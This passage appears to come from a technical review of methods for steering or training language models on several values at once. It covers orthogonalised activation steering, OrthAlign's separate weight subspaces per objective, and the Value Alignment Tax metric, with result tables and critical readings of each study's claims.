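| Setting levels, measured trait first | 0.975 |
| Setting levels, measured trait last | 0.355 |
| Setting levels in orthogonal coordinates | 0.827 |

The orthogonal method cut the interference by 45% compared with plain addition. But setting the levels without orthogonalising them reduced it further, to an average of 0.665 over the two orders. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from setting levels instead of adding vectors. The results for wealth-seeking and short-sightedness also suggest this. The two vectors were already almost orthogonal (cosine 0.03), yet setting the levels cut interference with the wealth-seeking score from 0.571 to 0.223 with orthogonal coordinates, and to 0.227 or 0.211 without them, depending on the order. Orthogonalisation does prevent the order from giving either trait priority.

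A more practical test involved a therapy chatbot that should be warm without being sycophantic. Before steering, the model preferred the sycophantic answer 85% of the time and the warm answer 61.5% of the time. Steering against sycophancy and towards warmth with plain addition reduced sycophancy to 51.5%, but it also reduced warmth to 30%. The orthogonal method reached the same level of sycophancy with warmth at 43%. This was better than plain addition, but the model was still much less warm than before steering, even though the developer had wanted to make it warmer.

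Ogasawara and colleagues argue that changing a few coordinates out of thousands should have little effect on the rest of the model, but earlier results give reason to doubt this. In Sheng and colleagues' experiments, the fixed refusal vector changed activations along only one direction in each steered layer, yet it reduced Gemma 2 9B's score on school mathematics from 79 to 0.

### Separate parts of the weights for each objective

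The same conflict arises when developers train a model on several objectives in turn. In *OrthAlign*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025) try to prevent it by giving each objective its own subspace of the weight changes. They further trained a fine-tuned Llama 3 model and a fine-tuned Mistral 7B to be harmless, then helpful, then truthful.

OrthAlign first trains a low-rank adapter for harmlessness and separates the main output directions of the resulting weight change from the rest. It then projects every gradient for the next objective onto directions that the harmlessness adapter barely uses. To decide how many of these directions the next objective can use, it strengthens some of them and measures how much the model's preference for safe answers weakens. It allows as many as it can while keeping at least two-thirds of the original preference score, so it accepts some interference from the start.

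OrthAlign's projection restricts which parts of a layer's output a weight change can affect, whereas NSPO's restricts which inputs the change responds to. Suppose the harmlessness adapter writes only to the first entry of a layer's output, and the helpfulness gradient has rows (2, 1) and (3, −1). OrthAlign keeps only the second row. For a harmful request with the input (1, 0), the new update leaves the first entry, and so the original safety signal, intact. But it changes the second entry by 3 times the step size, which may affect later layers.

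Lin, Xu and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule out such damage. It assumes safety is a score whose curvature is never negative, so an update with no first-order effect couldn't lower the score. But the curvature would be negative near a peak in safety, where the same update could lower the score.

The experimental results are better than the theory. The table shows scores after training on all three objectives with the UltraFeedback dataset. RSDPO, the strongest competing method here, generates several answers to each prompt and trains on the pair with the largest difference in reward.

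| Model and method | Harmless answers | Helpfulness win rate | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, before | 46.7% | 50.0% | 53.4 |
| Llama 3, ordinary DPO | 52.7% | 70.9% | 67.0 |
| Llama 3, RSDPO | 80.6% | 71.9% | 63.9 |
| Llama 3, OrthAlign | 87.3% | 71.6% | 66.6 |
| Mistral 7B, before | 20.2% | 26.8% | 43.0 |
| Mistral 7B, ordinary DPO | 27.1% | 72.9% | 66.6 |
| Mistral 7B, RSDPO | 71.9% | 73.2% | 63.3 |
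| Mistral 7B, OrthAlign | 78.0% | 75.5% | 65.3 |

OrthAlign made both models far more harmless than ordinary DPO did, with little or no loss on the other two objectives. The ICLR 2026 abstract of *OrthAlign* reports an average improvement of 13.96%, but this figure is harder to reproduce. Across both models and both helpfulness datasets, OrthAlign's average score is 3 to 6 points above the best competitor's, a relative gain of about 6%.

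The order of training also mattered. In a test on Llama 3 with two objectives, DPO on harmlessness alone gave 90.4% harmless answers, and adding helpfulness with OrthAlign lowered this only to 88.1%. In the opposite order, DPO on helpfulness alone gave a win rate of 77.2%, which fell to 61.9% after OrthAlign added harmlessness. This 15-point loss shows that the second objective interfered with the first, although Lin, Xu and colleagues describe the method as robust to training order because the average of the two scores changed by only about 2 points. A model that learns to refuse more requests will probably be less helpful on some of them, whichever part of its weights produces the refusals.

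None of these scores measures the alignment tax. Lin, Xu and colleagues tested only the training objectives, using AdvBench for harmlessness, AlpacaEval for helpfulness and TruthfulQA for truthfulness. The NSPO experiments used AlpacaEval to test general capability, but their training targeted only safety. Here training also targeted helpfulness, so a higher win rate is weak evidence that the model can still solve mathematics problems or write code.

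### Changes in other values and lost ability

The tax in *Value Alignment Tax* (Chen and Shen, 2026) measures how closely changes in a model's values are linked when a developer tries to change one of them. It does not measure lost general ability, so a model could lose half its mathematical ability with a tax of zero, or have a high tax with its mathematical ability intact.

Chen and Shen built 29,568 test items from everyday scenarios in which someone takes an action that expresses or suppresses one of Schwartz's values. A model rates the actions on a five-point scale before and after the intervention, which gives a shift in each value for each scenario. They then compute the rank correlation between the shifts in every pair of values. The tax for the whole system is

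√(sum of the squared correlations) / √(number of values)

As written, the formula includes each value's correlation with itself, which would make the tax at least 1. The published figures are around 0.1, so Chen and Shen presumably left these terms out. If so, a tax of 0.12 over ten values means the typical correlation between two values is only about 0.04.

A correlation also misses uniform changes. If steering towards security lowered tradition by 0.5 in every scenario, the shift in tradition wouldn't vary, so it couldn't correlate with anything. A developer would need both the correlation and Chen and Shen's separate measure, which divides the average shift in another value by the gain in the target value.

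The experiments used example-based prompts to strengthen security or weaken power, hedonism or stimulation in DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The change in the target value ranged from −0.18 to 0.83, while the tax stayed between 0.09 and 0.15, so a large intended change didn't necessarily bring a large tax. Conformity, tradition and security were often among the values most closely tied to the others.

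Chen and Shen also trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to place less weight on power. In their detailed results, the best gain was 0.125 with DPO and 0.029 with supervised fine-tuning, and four of the six versions trained with supervised fine-tuning moved in the wrong direction. These results contradict their statement that supervised fine-tuning achieved a higher gain than DPO with only a modest rise in the tax.

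Few of these studies tested for lost ability. The table covers their main experiments.

| Study | Values steered or trained | Test of general capability |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | One at a time | Four MMLU subjects |
| Ma and colleagues | Up to six together | Ordinary text, with attention heads suppressed instead of steered |
| Pan and colleagues | One target, corrected for overlap with the others | Fluency and perplexity only |
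| Ogasawara and colleagues | Two together | None |
| Lin, Xu and colleagues | Two or three in sequence | None outside the training objectives |
| Chen and Shen | One at a time | None |

Only Jin and colleagues tested knowledge during steering, and they steered one value at a time. Researchers have largely not measured how much steering several values together reduces a model's knowledge or mathematical ability. The loss could be larger than with one value, because each added vector can disturb general capability in its own way, and correcting for overlap can make the combined vector longer.
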